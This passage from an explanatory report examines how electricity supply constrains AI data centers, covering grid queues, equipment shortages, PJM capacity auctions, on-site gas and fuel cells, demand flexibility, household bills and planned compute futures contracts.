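Faster studies alone would not fix the problem. In PJM, projects totaling about 57 GW have finished their studies and have either an agreement or an offer of one. But since 2020, developers with signed agreements have abandoned about 24 GW before it produced any power, mostly because they could not get permits, equipment or finance. Works in Progress proposes auctioning places in the queue, which would favor developers who expect to overcome these obstacles but would not shorten the wait for transformers.

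There are no comparable median waits for data centers, but Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe a common experience. A utility promises a developer 500 megawatts in 2027, then says it can't deliver until 2029 because it can't get the transformers and high-voltage circuit breakers. Developers increasingly have to post large deposits or commit to paying for the power whether they use it or not, while the utility often pays no penalty for being late.

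### Transformers and turbines

A transformer changes the voltage of electricity, raising it for long-distance transmission and lowering it for use. Every large power plant and data center needs at least one. American electricity use was almost flat from 2005 to 2023, so manufacturers had little reason to prepare for a boom. The table gives SemiAnalysis' estimates from June 2026.

| Item | Usual time | Time in 2026 |
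|---|---|---|
| Gas turbine | About 18 months | Three to four years |
| Transformer for a power plant | About 18 months | Three to four years |
| Complete gas power plant | About two years | At least four years |

NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* reports longer waits for transformers, of 24 to 30 months before the AI boom and four to five years now. The two sources may be counting different types of transformer. In either case, a utility that orders one in late 2026 may not receive it until 2030, when a chip bought in 2026 will be several generations old.

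### Why a connection is worth more than cheap power

The share of AI's costs that goes to electricity is small enough to work out on the back of an envelope. Suppose that an H100, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts and that electricity costs $0.08 per kilowatt-hour:

1.4 kW × $0.08 = $0.11 an hour

Assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip, electricity costs about 5% of the hourly price of a one-year H100 rental, which was $2.35 in March 2026. That power figure may be a little low. The H100 has a maximum power of 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that GPUs account for about 40% of an AI data center's power use, which implies 1.75 kilowatts per chip. Electricity would then cost $0.14 an hour, or 6% of the rental price.

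Newer chips draw more power but also rent for far more. If 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips draw 50 megawatts, each uses about $0.17 of electricity an hour. In late November 2026, Ornn's rental price for the closely related B300 was $10.87 an hour, so electricity came to less than 2% of the rental price.

If the price of electricity doubled and the owner passed on the whole increase, the H100's rental price would rise about 5%, from $2.35 to $2.46 an hour. That is small compared with the 38% rise in H100 rents over the five months to March 2026. If customers rent 1% less for every 1% rise in price, they would rent about 5% fewer GPU-hours.

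The owner of an H100 loses $2.35 in earnings for every hour the chip has no power, or about $20,600 over a year. If electricity were the only running cost, the owner could pay up to $1.68 per kilowatt-hour, 21 times the assumed electricity price, without losing money by keeping the chip on.

Developers accept expensive power to avoid a delay because chips bring in far more rent than their electricity costs. One gigawatt can run about 714,000 H100s. Renting them out at $2.35 an hour each would bring in $14.7 billion a year, and their electricity would cost $0.7 billion. A developer who paid double for power to open a year earlier would gain $14.7 billion in rent and pay an extra $0.7 billion a year, so the higher bills would take 21 years to equal the extra rent. This overstates the loss from waiting, because a developer who knows about the delay can put off buying the chips. But even if only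 a fifth of the rent were profit, one year's profit would cover the higher bills for four years.

### Is power less of a bottleneck than people think?

CSIS argued that electricity is the tightest limit on American computing capacity. Epoch AI's December 2025 essay *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* argued that power is less of a bottleneck than people think.

The cost arithmetic supports Epoch AI. Buyers who could afford many times the normal price of power can turn to the costlier alternatives that Dylan Patel listed. They can also choose among sites. If one utility can't supply power until 2030, a developer can look for another that has spare capacity, and SemiAnalysis reports that the best developers find capacity the utilities didn't know they had. AI is also still small compared with the power system. Even 50 GW of American AI data centers, which Epoch AI and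 EPRI considered plausible by 2030, would be about 5% of the country's generating capacity.

Later events partly support this. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say the small number of large gas turbine makers limited on-site generation far less than many people had feared, because developers bought engines and fuel cells from other companies. The IEA's satellite tracking shows that the capacity of specialized AI data centers more than tripled in 18 months.

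Reports of delays, however, suggest that power is holding data centers back. NYU DRI says that nearly half of the 12 GW of data centers planned in America for 2026 faced delays or cancellation, and blames a shortage of power equipment. SemiAnalysis, which tracks data centers building by building, considers such headlines "often overblown" and expects 21 GW to open that year. The two clearly count different sets of projects. A count of delayed projects is also a poor measure of lost computing, because a site that opens two months late counts the same as one that never opens. If 6 GW of projects each slipped by six months, the loss would equal 3 GW running for a year, or 10% of the world's AI data center capacity at the end of 2025. That loss would matter, but it is much smaller than "nearly half" suggests.

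Some of those delays would have reduced computing capacity very little, because memory, packaging and advanced wafers were also scarce in 2026. A site that opened on time without chips would have added no capacity. This makes it hard to tell from 2026 how tightly power alone would have limited AI.

Meeting demand will be harder in the coming years. Sales of AI computing power have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, while the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by about 40% a year. If both trends continue, each year's new chips will need 2.5 ÷ 1.4 = 1.8 times as much new power capacity as the previous year's. SemiAnalysis expects annual additions of accredited supply to the American grid to grow from 15 GW to a little over 20 GW by the end of the decade. The grid can't keep up with that growth in chips, so on-site generation, flexible demand and data centers in other countries would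 have to make up the difference, or chip sales would have to slow.

The IEA's projections give an idea of how large a slowdown could be. If AI-focused data centers triple their electricity use in five years, their use will grow by an average of 25% a year, half the rate of 2025. With hardware that is 40% more efficient each year, their computing could grow 1.75-fold a year (1.25 × 1.4) instead of 2.5-fold. If algorithms still improved 3-fold a year, as in the earlier illustration, effective compute would grow 5.2-fold a year instead of 7.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that is 18% slower, and a thousandfold increase would take about nine months longer.

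Electricity would cause only part of that delay, because the IEA also cites the memory shortage and the difficulty of raising so much money. The IEA's projections have changed little since 2025, while AI companies' spending plans have grown enormously. But the calculation suggests that Epoch AI and the IEA can both be largely right. Slow grid connections can keep AI computing well below what developers want, yet delay progress by months rather than stop it.

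### Spreading training across distant sites

A single large training run is the hardest kind of AI work to power, because it has traditionally needed all its chips in one place. Epoch AI and EPRI forecast how much power such runs will need by starting with the growth in training compute, about 4- to 5-fold a year, and dividing it by the growth in hardware efficiency and in the length of training runs. With middling values, this gives

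4.5 ÷ 1.4 ÷ 1.15 = 2.8-fold growth in power a year

Their range is 2.2- to 2.9-fold, which gives the 4 to 16 GW in the table above. They did not check whether anyone could supply that much power to one run. A developer without enough power could train for longer, since 2 GW for 200 days provides the same energy as 4 GW for 100 days. But many runs already last more than 100 days, and a model that takes much longer may be out of date by the time it is finished.

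The alternative is to divide the run among several data centers. Each site keeps a copy of the model and trains it on different data. The sites then exchange the changes they have calculated and apply the average to every copy, so the copies stay identical.

Distance adds little delay, since light takes about 15 milliseconds to travel 3,000 kilometers through optical fiber. The amount of data is a bigger problem. For a model with a trillion parameters, each stored as two bytes, one full set of changes is 2 terabytes. Sending it over a link that carries 1 terabit a second takes 16 seconds, and the sites have to do this repeatedly. Developers can buy faster links, compress the changes or exchange them less often. But if the sites wait too long between exchanges, their copies of the model become too different, and the model may learn less from the same amount of computing.

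Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses. In October 2025, Epoch AI outlined a much larger distributed training run, which would use 10 GW across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. Each site would need about 830 MW, less than Colossus 2 could draw a year later, so no site would have to be larger than those companies have already built.

Splitting a training run across many sites helps more with delivering electricity than with generating it. Twelve utilities may each be able to supply one more large customer even if none can supply 10 GW alone, and their demand may peak at different hours. But the run still needs 10 GW in total, and it now needs a dozen grid connections, any of which could be late. Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites before they rely on splitting runs this way.

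Most AI computing is easier to place than the largest training runs. In 2025, Epoch AI and EPRI estimated that training, experiments and inference each used roughly a third of AI's power. Inference can be spread across many sites, because different data centers can answer different users. If inference and smaller experiments take a growing share of that power, developers will be able to use more of the spare capacity scattered across existing grids, even if they can't find enough power in one place for the largest training runs.

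## How do power markets respond to data centers?

Data centers have helped push up electricity prices in parts of the United States, and higher prices should encourage companies to build power plants. In the region run by the grid operator PJM, the price of capacity rose 11-fold between the auctions for 2024/25 and 2028/29. The last of those auctions drew only about half a gigawatt of new supply. Much of the response to demand is bypassing PJM's market. By September 2026, suppliers held firm orders for 75 GW of generating equipment for AI companies' own sites.

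### How markets set the price of electricity

In a wholesale energy market, the grid operator calls on the cheapest plants first but pays every plant the price of the last offer it needs, which is usually close to the running cost of the plant that made it. With the average running costs given earlier, the price would be $47 per megawatt-hour when a gas plant supplies the last unit and $356 when an oil plant does. A coal plant that costs $31 per megawatt-hour to run would earn $16 above its running cost at the gas price and $325 at the oil price. A little extra demand at a busy hour can raise the price of all the electricity sold in that hour.

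Some plants run only on the hottest and coldest days and may not earn enough in those hours to stay open. A capacity market pays them to be available at peak demand in a future year. PJM forecasts the peak, adds a reserve, and draws a downward-sloping demand curve, so it pays less per megawatt when capacity is plentiful. It accepts offers from the cheapest up until they meet the curve, and pays all accepted offers the same price.

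The latest price in PJM's capacity auction was $325 per megawatt-day, or about $119,000 a year for each megawatt of accredited supply. The auction's rules require about 940 MW of accredited supply for each gigawatt of peak demand, so capacity for a one-gigawatt data center would cost about $112 million a year. Under the five-year contracts described earlier, that data center would earn $9.7 to $18.7 billion a year. A charge of about 1% of revenue gives the owner little reason to build a smaller data center or build it elsewhere.

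### Five auctions in PJM

The prices, totals and reserves below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The data center figures come from PJM's independent market monitor, which recalculates each auction without existing and forecast data center demand.

| Year of supply | Price per megawatt-day | Total cost | Part due to data centers | Reserves bought (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
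| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | – | 20.4% (17.7%) |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 18.5% (17.8%) |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 (cap) | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 18.9% (18.6%) |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 (cap) | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 14.9% (20.0%) |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 (cap) | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 14.7% (20.0%) |

The price jumped in the auction for 2025/26 because supply shrank while demand grew. S&P Global reported that about 6.6 GW of generation had dropped out, partly because plants had retired. PJM had also changed its rules, partly by reducing the credit that many plants receive for being available at the peak. In the previous auction, owners had offered 8.5 GW more than PJM bought. This time they offered only 1.0 GW more, so PJM had to accept nearly all of the most expensive offers.

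PJM's market monitor attributed $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion total cost of the last four auctions to data centers, according to Utility Dive. In the latest auction, about $10 billion of the cost was not attributed to data centers, and that alone is more than four times the total for 2024/25. PJM has had a minimum price as well as a maximum since the auction for 2026/27. At the minimum of $175 per megawatt-day, the capacity bought in the latest auction would have cost about $8.8 billion.

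Most of the data centers behind these estimates did not exist yet. For 2027/28, Utility Dive reported that the monitor attributed $6.2 billion of its $6.5 billion estimate to data centers that had not been built. PJM has to buy capacity in advance because power plants take years to build, so customers pay for the forecast demand even if the data centers never open.

### Why high prices brought so few power plants

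PJM's latest auction secured 525 MW of new supply, or 0.4% of what PJM bought, with 317 MW from new plants and 208 MW from upgrades to existing or planned ones. That was down from 774 MW in the previous auction and about 2,700 MW in the one before that. The total capacity on offer still rose by 3.4 GW, mainly because PJM credited existing plants with more capacity and owners held less back.

Two years is too short for most projects to respond. PJM normally holds these auctions more than three years before the supply is due, but it held this one about 23 months before. A new gas plant takes at least four years. Early in 2026, PJM asked companies what they could build, and most of the projects they described would open in the early 2030s (Charles River Associates, *PJM Reliability Backstop RFI Summary*, 2026). Even approved projects often stall over permits, equipment or finance, as described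 earlier.

Investors also have to guess what prices will be when a plant opens. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) argues that uncertainty about data center growth and PJM's own rules has made new plants unattractive. Each auction sets the price for only one year, but a gas plant has to earn money for decades. If half the planned data centers never open, the shortage could disappear before the plant's owner has repaid its loans.

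The price cap may add to that uncertainty. It began as a settlement of a complaint by Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro. In April 2025, FERC, the federal energy regulator, approved it for two auctions (S&P Global, 2025), and PJM has since extended it to two more.

In the short run, the cap hardly reduces supply. When PJM simulated the latest auction without it, the price rose to about $555 in most of the region. Customers would have paid $13.3 billion more for only 77 MW of extra capacity, or $173 million per extra megawatt for a single year, because owners had already sold nearly everything they had at $325.

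The simulation used the offers owners made, so it can't show which plants a higher price would have attracted later. A developer who starts a plant now cares about prices in the 2030s, and a cap politicians have already extended once might last until then. The case for a cap is therefore strongest when developers expect it to be temporary.

PJM has also proposed a one-time purchase, called the reliability backstop, that would pay for new capacity for up to 15 years. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026) describes a plan to take bids in March 2027 and pay an average of up to $555 per megawatt-day. Over 15 years, that is about $3 million per megawatt, enough to cover much of the cost of building a gas plant. By comparison, one year at $325 per megawatt-day brings in about $119,000 per megawatt, with no guaranteed revenue for the following year.

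PJM first wanted to buy about 6,800 MW. After utilities lowered their forecasts of demand from large users, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated that PJM might need as little as 630 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). Earlier in the year, Jefferies had interpreted a similar cut in PJM's forecast as delay rather than weak demand, according to Utility Dive. That may be true again, but investors have good reason to hesitate before building to meet an estimated shortage that a revised forecast can shrink by 90%.

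The next regular auction, for 2029/30, was due in December 2026 with a cap of $337.83, according to PJM's *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026). In November, the market monitor and state consumer advocates asked PJM to delay the auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast, warning that customers could otherwise pay billions unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). The monitor would rather have data centers arrange their own generation or buy capacity under 15-year contracts in a separate auction.

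### Texas does without a capacity market

ERCOT, which runs a separate grid covering most of Texas, pays plants mainly for the electricity they sell. To keep rarely used plants in business, the state allows the price to rise to $5,000 per megawatt-hour when supply is short. At that price, a plant could earn as much in 24 hours as PJM's capacity market pays for a year.

High prices during shortages in Texas reward whatever can deliver power in those hours, including batteries, which companies built quickly. If investors build too much, they bear the losses instead of the state's electricity customers. But their income is unpredictable, since a mild summer might have almost no hours of very high prices. In February 2021, a winter storm froze gas wells and power plants, and millions of Texans lost power. The price stayed at its limit, then $9,000 per megawatt-hour, for days, but high prices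 couldn't restart frozen plants.

Texas has added supply faster than PJM, partly because of its market design, but also because it connects plants faster and has plenty of sun, land and gas. Texas also uses some planning, such as a 2025 law that requires new data centers drawing 75 MW or more to be able to cut their power use in an emergency.

### Gas turbines and engines on site

AI companies can avoid much of the wait for the grid by generating their own power. The most detailed recent account is *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, a SemiAnalysis report by Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026). In the second quarter of 2026 alone, customers ordered about 20 GW of the 75 GW mentioned above. Far less is running, and Holbrook and colleagues expected on-site plants to power about 3 GW of American computing equipment by the end of 2026.

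They put the cost of an islanded power plant, one that runs without the grid, at about $5 billion for each gigawatt of computing equipment. They also estimate that a gigawatt used for inference can bring in $100 billion a year at a gross margin of over 90%. On those figures an AI developer could pay for the plant in 20 days:

$5 billion ÷ ($100 billion × 0.9) × 365 = 20 days

The revenue figure can't be typical. At that rate, the roughly 30 GW of AI data centers at the end of 2025 would bring in $3 trillion a year. Much of their capacity goes to training and experiments, which earn nothing directly, and many customers pay lower prices.

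The argument still holds with more cautious numbers. A site and its chips cost $43 to $57 billion per gigawatt, so a $5 billion power plant adds about 10%. The lowest of the five-year rents, $9.7 billion a year, would cover the plant in about six months. The electricity is not especially expensive either. Spread over ten years of constant use, the plant costs $57 per megawatt-hour. Gas at about $2.90 per million British thermal units (MMBtu), the September 2026 price, would add roughly $23, for a total of $80 before interest and maintenance. At the time, wholesale power in PJM for the busy hours of 2027 cost about $84, according to ENGIE Resources' *PJM Market update* (2026).

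The main problem is getting the equipment. Turbine makers are sold out, and a new customer can't expect delivery before about 2031. Some buyers reserved turbines without having a site for them and are now selling their places in line. In one sale, the buyer paid 16% more than the factory price, or 46% more counting all costs.

Piston engines are easier to get because more companies can make them. Holbrook and colleagues counted 22 manufacturers with large orders for off-grid data centers, up from 12 a year earlier. One of them, INNIO, plans to raise its output from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030. OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will use more than 500 INNIO engines of 4.25 MW each to power 1.4 GW of computing equipment. The engines total about 2.1 GW because the site also needs spares and power for cooling.

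The growth of engine manufacturing suggests that supply is much more elastic for electricity at a data center than for capacity in PJM's auctions. Data center buyers can pay far more than a utility would, and they accept machines that utilities don't want. But on-site power plants still need transformers and switchgear, which are scarce too.

Air permits can take a year or more. Under federal rules, a plant that could emit more than 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year usually needs a full review. With good emission controls, about 259 MW of gas generation running all year would reach that threshold. The developers of Project Jupiter, an Oracle data center in New Mexico, tried to stay just under the threshold by splitting a much larger plant in two and promising to limit emissions from each half. After about 7,155 public comments, they withdrew the plan in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells.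 Their pipeline also missed its August deadline, and regulators had not yet approved a route by then.

Running without a grid is also technically difficult. At xAI's first Memphis site, the chips' power use jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which can wear out a turbine's shaft, so the company added 150 MW of batteries to smooth out the swings. Many developers therefore plan to connect to the grid later and keep their own plant as a backup.

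### Fuel cells, solar and batteries

Fuel cells turn gas into electricity without burning it, which makes permits easier to get. The new design for Project Jupiter would emit about 37 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, around 92% less than the turbines. In Texas, the developers of a proposed 560 MW fuel-cell plant got a permit in less than four weeks for a $900 fee, although a permit doesn't mean they have a customer or the money to build.

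Fuel cells generally cost more to buy than engines, and nearly all the orders tracked by Holbrook and colleagues went to one company, Bloom Energy. Fuel cells also respond slowly when a data center's demand jumps, so they need supercapacitors, which can release electricity almost instantly. Project Jupiter might need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, while the largest existing installation has 58 MW. In August, New Mexico's Supreme Court halted the new permit process for the project's fuel cells.

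Solar panels with batteries need no gas and no air permit, and manufacturers can deliver large numbers quickly. The cloud company Crusoe runs a small data center in Nevada on 12 megawatts of solar panels and 63 megawatt-hours of used electric-car batteries, with the grid as backup. Crusoe reported 99.2% availability over seven months, which would mean about 70 hours without power in a year, compared with about six hours for the average American grid connection.

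Running a large data center on solar power takes a lot of equipment. A data center that draws a constant 1 GW uses 24 gigawatt-hours a day. If solar panels produce a quarter of their maximum output on average, it needs 4 GW of them, covering roughly 100 square kilometers, and perhaps 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries for the night. At an assumed $1 per watt for panels and $200 per kilowatt-hour for batteries, that costs $7.2 billion. Compared with the $5 billion plant, it would save about $200 million a year in gas, so recovering the extra $2.2 billion would take 11 years. Getting through a week of winter clouds would require more panels or a backup generator. Solar is therefore easier to use to save fuel at a site that also has gas or a grid connection.

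### Nuclear plants and long-term contracts

Restarting a closed nuclear plant is cheaper and faster than building one, but few closed plants are in good enough condition to restart. In 2024, the power company Constellation agreed to restart an 835 MW reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and sell the power to Microsoft for 20 years. It expected the restart to cost $1.6 billion and later set a target date of 2027. Google made a similar agreement in 2025 for the 615 MW Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, which is due to restart in 2029.

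New nuclear reactors have been slow and expensive to build. The two most recent large ones in America, at Vogtle in Georgia, cost about $35 billion for 2.2 GW and opened seven years late. That is around $16 billion per gigawatt, three times the cost of an islanded gas plant. Several AI companies have signed agreements for smaller designs, but developers don't expect the first of these to open before about 2030. In PJM's latest auction, the nuclear capacity on offer grew by only 125 MW.

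The Microsoft and Google deals are power purchase agreements, in which a buyer promises to pay an agreed price for a plant's electricity for many years. Such an agreement can add supply if it lets the owner borrow enough to build or restart a plant. If the plant is already running, the agreement mostly moves its output from one customer to another. One Texas arrangement pairs an existing 1,099 MW gas plant with a 760 MW data center. To protect other customers, ERCOT can require the data center to cut its use or switch to backup power, and can require the plant to return its full output to the grid within 30 minutes.

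*The capacity market crisis is a design problem* (Greene and Willey, 2026) argues that PJM's price spikes come from relying too heavily on short-term prices, not from competition itself. Longer contracts would give power plant builders steadier income and expose households less to each auction, but they become an expensive obligation if demand falls. In a competitive market, the data center's owner should bear that obligation because it knows its own plans best. Charles River Associates found that PJM's utilities like the idea of matching large users with new plants but lack the rules and approvals to do it. The utilities said they would need at least six months to get ready, and some said more than a year.

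### Data centers that cut their use at the peak

The cheapest way to serve more data centers may be to use existing power plants better. In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much new demand American grids could take if that new demand fell at the busiest times. They used hourly demand from 22 grid areas that account for about 95% of the national peak. For each area, they treated past seasonal peaks as the limit, added a constant new load, and calculated how often the total would exceed the limit.

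| Share of new users' annual consumption cut | New demand the grids could take |
|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW |
| 0.5% | 98 GW |
| 1% | 126 GW |

A 0.25% cut in annual electricity use equals 22 hours of use at full power. In practice, the reductions would be partial and spread over about 85 hours, in episodes averaging less than two hours. The estimated 76 GW is more than twice the capacity of all the world's AI data centers at the end of 2025.

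The study's figure is an upper estimate because the researchers didn't check whether power lines could deliver the electricity to particular sites. They also assumed that grids could serve their past peaks again. PJM no longer has enough accredited supply to meet its reserve target, so some of the room for new demand the study found there may already be gone.

Trials suggest that data centers can adjust their power use in response to the grid, at least on a small scale. In Phoenix in 2025, the startup Emerald AI reduced the power use of 256 GPUs by 25% for three hours by slowing or delaying less urgent work. CSIS also describes a demonstration in which Verrus, a data center company, used a 70 MW test site to show that cooling and other equipment could respond to the grid. An adviser to Emerald AI wrote the CSIS piece. Neither trial shows how a gigawatt campus would behave.

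Money alone gives data centers little incentive to join demand response programs. PJM pays customers who agree to cut their use the same capacity price as power plants, about $119,000 per megawatt-year. A megawatt of H100s earned about $1,680 an hour at March 2026 rents, so the payment makes up for 71 hours of lost rent a year. For newer chips, which rented for over $10 per chip-hour in November, it makes up for only about 23 hours. The amount of demand response offered in PJM's latest auction fell slightly.

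Faster access to the grid is a much better reward, because a data center gains far more by opening a year earlier than it loses by giving up 22 hours a year.

In July 2026, PJM proposed a tougher version of this idea that would let it cut off large users during power shortages if they lacked matching new generation (Aton, 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*). FERC rejected most of the plan in October because it intruded on states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). For now, regulatory rules are a bigger obstacle to flexible data centers than engineering is.

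### What happens to household bills

New demand can lower bills as well as raise them. Suppose a grid costs $100 million a year to maintain and delivers 2 billion kilowatt-hours, so customers pay 5 cents per kilowatt-hour for maintenance. If a data center raises deliveries to 2.5 billion and the grid needs no upgrades, that charge falls to 4 cents.

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2025 that states where electricity use grew faster between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller increases in retail prices, or even falling prices after adjusting for inflation. This is a correlation across states, and cheap power may itself attract data centers. The study period also had much more spare capacity and ended before PJM's high capacity prices took effect in June 2025.

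Wholesale power in PJM cost 50% more in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Monitoring Analytics (2026), the region's market monitor. Its figures imply that energy accounted for about 60% of the increase and capacity for about a third. *Grid Congestion, Not Gas, Drove Biggest Slice of PJM Price Spike* (Marcellus Drilling News, 2026), which draws on the monitor's work, reports that grid congestion was the largest single cause of the price spike.

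Utility Dive (2026) reported that data centers added $10.48 per megawatt-hour through capacity charges in the year to July, or 9% of the wholesale cost. A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay $9.43 more a month if its supplier passed on the average cost. The full cost is probably higher, because these figures leave out any effect on energy and transmission prices.

*$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) argues instead that residents' bills have risen by about 20% mainly because of how PJM designs its auctions and models supply and demand. It estimates that modeling errors alone cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. The three authors work for SemiAnalysis, which sells research to the data center industry. Their argument doesn't really contradict the monitor's, because data centers tightened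 the market and the auction then turned a small shortage into a higher price for every megawatt. Either less demand or a better auction would have reduced the bill, so the two estimates partly overlap.

Much of that money goes to the owners of existing plants. Some of it keeps open old plants that would otherwise close, but households' payments have done little to end the shortage that caused them. In March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from these costs. Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, says that PJM's current rules make the pledge impossible to keep. The planned backstop would at least charge areas for new capacity in proportion to their growth in large users.

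### Fuel shocks and the Hormuz crisis

The Strait of Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil and a similar share of its liquefied natural gas. The 2026 crisis there tested whether a fuel shortage abroad would raise the price data centers pay for power.

In the United States, the effect on gas prices seems to have been small. On September 8, 2026, gas for October delivery cost about $2.89 per MMBtu, according to ENGIE Resources, below the 2025 average of about $3.50. One September price doesn't show what happened earlier in the year, but there are good reasons to expect a small effect. America produces more gas than it uses, and its export terminals were already running close to full capacity, so foreign buyers could not get much more American gas by paying more. Expensive oil can even make American gas cheaper, because it encourages companies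 to drill for oil, which also produces gas.

Data centers in countries that import their gas are more exposed to gas prices. If the price there rose from $10 to $20 per MMBtu, a gas plant that uses 7 MMBtu per megawatt-hour would spend $70 more on fuel for each megawatt-hour. That would add 15 cents an hour to the cost of running a GB300, little more than 1% of the late November 2026 rent for a similar chip, so the data center would keep running.

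A fuel shortage would be more serious than high prices, and Taiwan's chip factories are more vulnerable to one than most data centers are. Before the crisis, Taiwan generated over 40% of its electricity from gas and bought about 30% of its liquefied gas from Qatar, whose tankers have to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. TSMC can afford expensive electricity, but if Taiwan had to ration power, AI companies everywhere would eventually get fewer chips.

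## Would trading in compute bring more of it?

Power companies have long used futures to hedge against swings in electricity prices, and several American exchanges want to offer AI companies similar protection against swings in GPU rental prices. Supporters argue that compute futures would also increase supply, because a company that can lock in a price takes less risk when it builds a data center. Futures probably would help smaller builders add capacity over several years. But they would have done little to relieve the shortage of 2026, when memory, packaging and advanced wafers were the scarcest inputs and their makers had almost nothing left to sell.

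### The planned contracts

A futures contract fixes a price now for a later date. If the market price on that date is above the fixed price, the seller pays the buyer the difference, and if it is below, the buyer pays the seller. Most of the planned compute contracts are cash-settled, so nobody delivers any GPU time.

In May, CME Group (2026), one of the world's largest operators of futures exchanges, announced contracts based on Silicon Data's index of on-demand rents. A week later, ICE (2026), which owns the New York Stock Exchange, announced contracts based on Ornn's index of completed rentals. In July, ICE (2026) announced another plan, this time with the compute exchange NATIVX. In September, Nodal Exchange (2026), which specializes in electricity futures, said it would use indexes from the data firm Compute Desk. The trading company Architect has bought a licensed exchange and plans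 to launch it as the American Innovation Exchange, according to Markets Media's *Architect Financial to Launch U.S. Futures Exchange* (2026).

| Exchange | Price index | What the contracts cover | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CME | Silicon Data | H100, B200 | Cash |
| ICE | Ornn | H100, H200, B200 and others | Cash |
| ICE | NATIVX | GPU time and network connections, adjusted for energy | Cash |
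| Nodal | Compute Desk | Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips | Cash |
| American Innovation Exchange | Partnership with Compute Desk | GPUs from several vendors | Holders can convert to real GPU capacity |

The NATIVX index adjusts for energy to remove differences in GPU rents caused by local power prices. But electricity is such a small part of rents that these matter much less than the differences between long and short contracts or between old and new chips.

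CME has published the most detail about its contracts. Each one covers 730 GPU-hours, or one GPU rented for an average month (365 ÷ 12 × 24 hours). A one-cent change in the hourly price changes the contract's value by $7.30. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) sets out a separate contract for each of the next 36 months.

### Waiting for the regulator

CME planned to start trading on October 5, 2026. In August, CME Group (2026) said the launch depended on review by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that regulates futures. American law allows exchanges to list only contracts that are hard to manipulate.

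On August 19, eight days after CME set its launch date, the CFTC published its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026). The request raises basic doubts about these contracts, though it proposes no new rules. Companies negotiate most compute deals in private, one provider's GPU-hour may not be equivalent to another's, and a few large firms may have considerable power over prices. The CFTC asks whether it should permit a contract that depends on prices it may be unable to check. The size of the market is also uncertain. The CFTC cites an estimate that the compute installed at the end of 2025 provides services worth between $430 billion and $1.3 trillion a year.

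The agency's chairman, Michael Selig, nevertheless favors the idea. *Great Question. Let's Break It Down* (Larsen, Littman and colleagues, 2026) quotes him as saying, "America cannot win the AI race without a robust derivatives market for compute." The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended improving the financial market for compute, to help startups and academics get access to computing power.

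CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, questioned why the review was taking so long when the prediction-market company Kalshi already offered a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). By September it was clear that CME would miss its date (Campbell, *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*). The CFTC extended its review of the two CME contracts to November 9, citing "novel or complex issues" and its unfinished consultation (EconoTimes, 2026, *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures*). In late October the exchanges were still preparing to launch, and the CFTC had received more than 100 responses (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*).

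Some compute contracts already trade. Kalshi's product is one, and Architect's existing exchange, AX, offers perpetual futures on GPUs and memory, according to the trading software company Trading Technologies. A perpetual future has no end date, and regular payments between buyers and sellers keep its price close to the index. That suits a company with a continuing rental bill. But because a perpetual future has only one current price, someone planning a data center for 2028 can't use it to find out what traders expect GPUs to rent for that year.

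### How a startup would hedge

Suppose a startup will need 1,000 H100s for a month next year and worries that rents will rise. It buys 1,000 of CME's contracts for that month at $2.90. Together they cover exactly the time it needs:

1,000 contracts × 730 GPU-hours = 730,000 GPU-hours

If the index averages $3.50 over the month, the contracts pay the difference of $0.60 an hour:

730,000 × $0.60 = $438,000

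The startup rents its GPUs at the new price for $2,555,000. After the payment from the futures, its net cost is $2,117,000, or $2.90 per GPU-hour. At CME's non-member rates, trading and settling the contracts would cost $6,850, less than one cent per GPU-hour, plus whatever a broker charges.

The next table adds a case in which rents fall and two cases in which the startup's own rent differs from the index.

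| Index average | Startup's own rent | Rent for the month | Gain or loss on futures | Net cost per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.50 | $3.50 | $2,555,000 | +$438,000 | $2.90 |
| $2.40 | $2.40 | $1,752,000 | −$365,000 | $2.90 |
| $3.50 | $4.10 | $2,993,000 | +$438,000 | $3.50 |
| $2.40 | $2.90 | $2,117,000 | −$365,000 | $3.40 |

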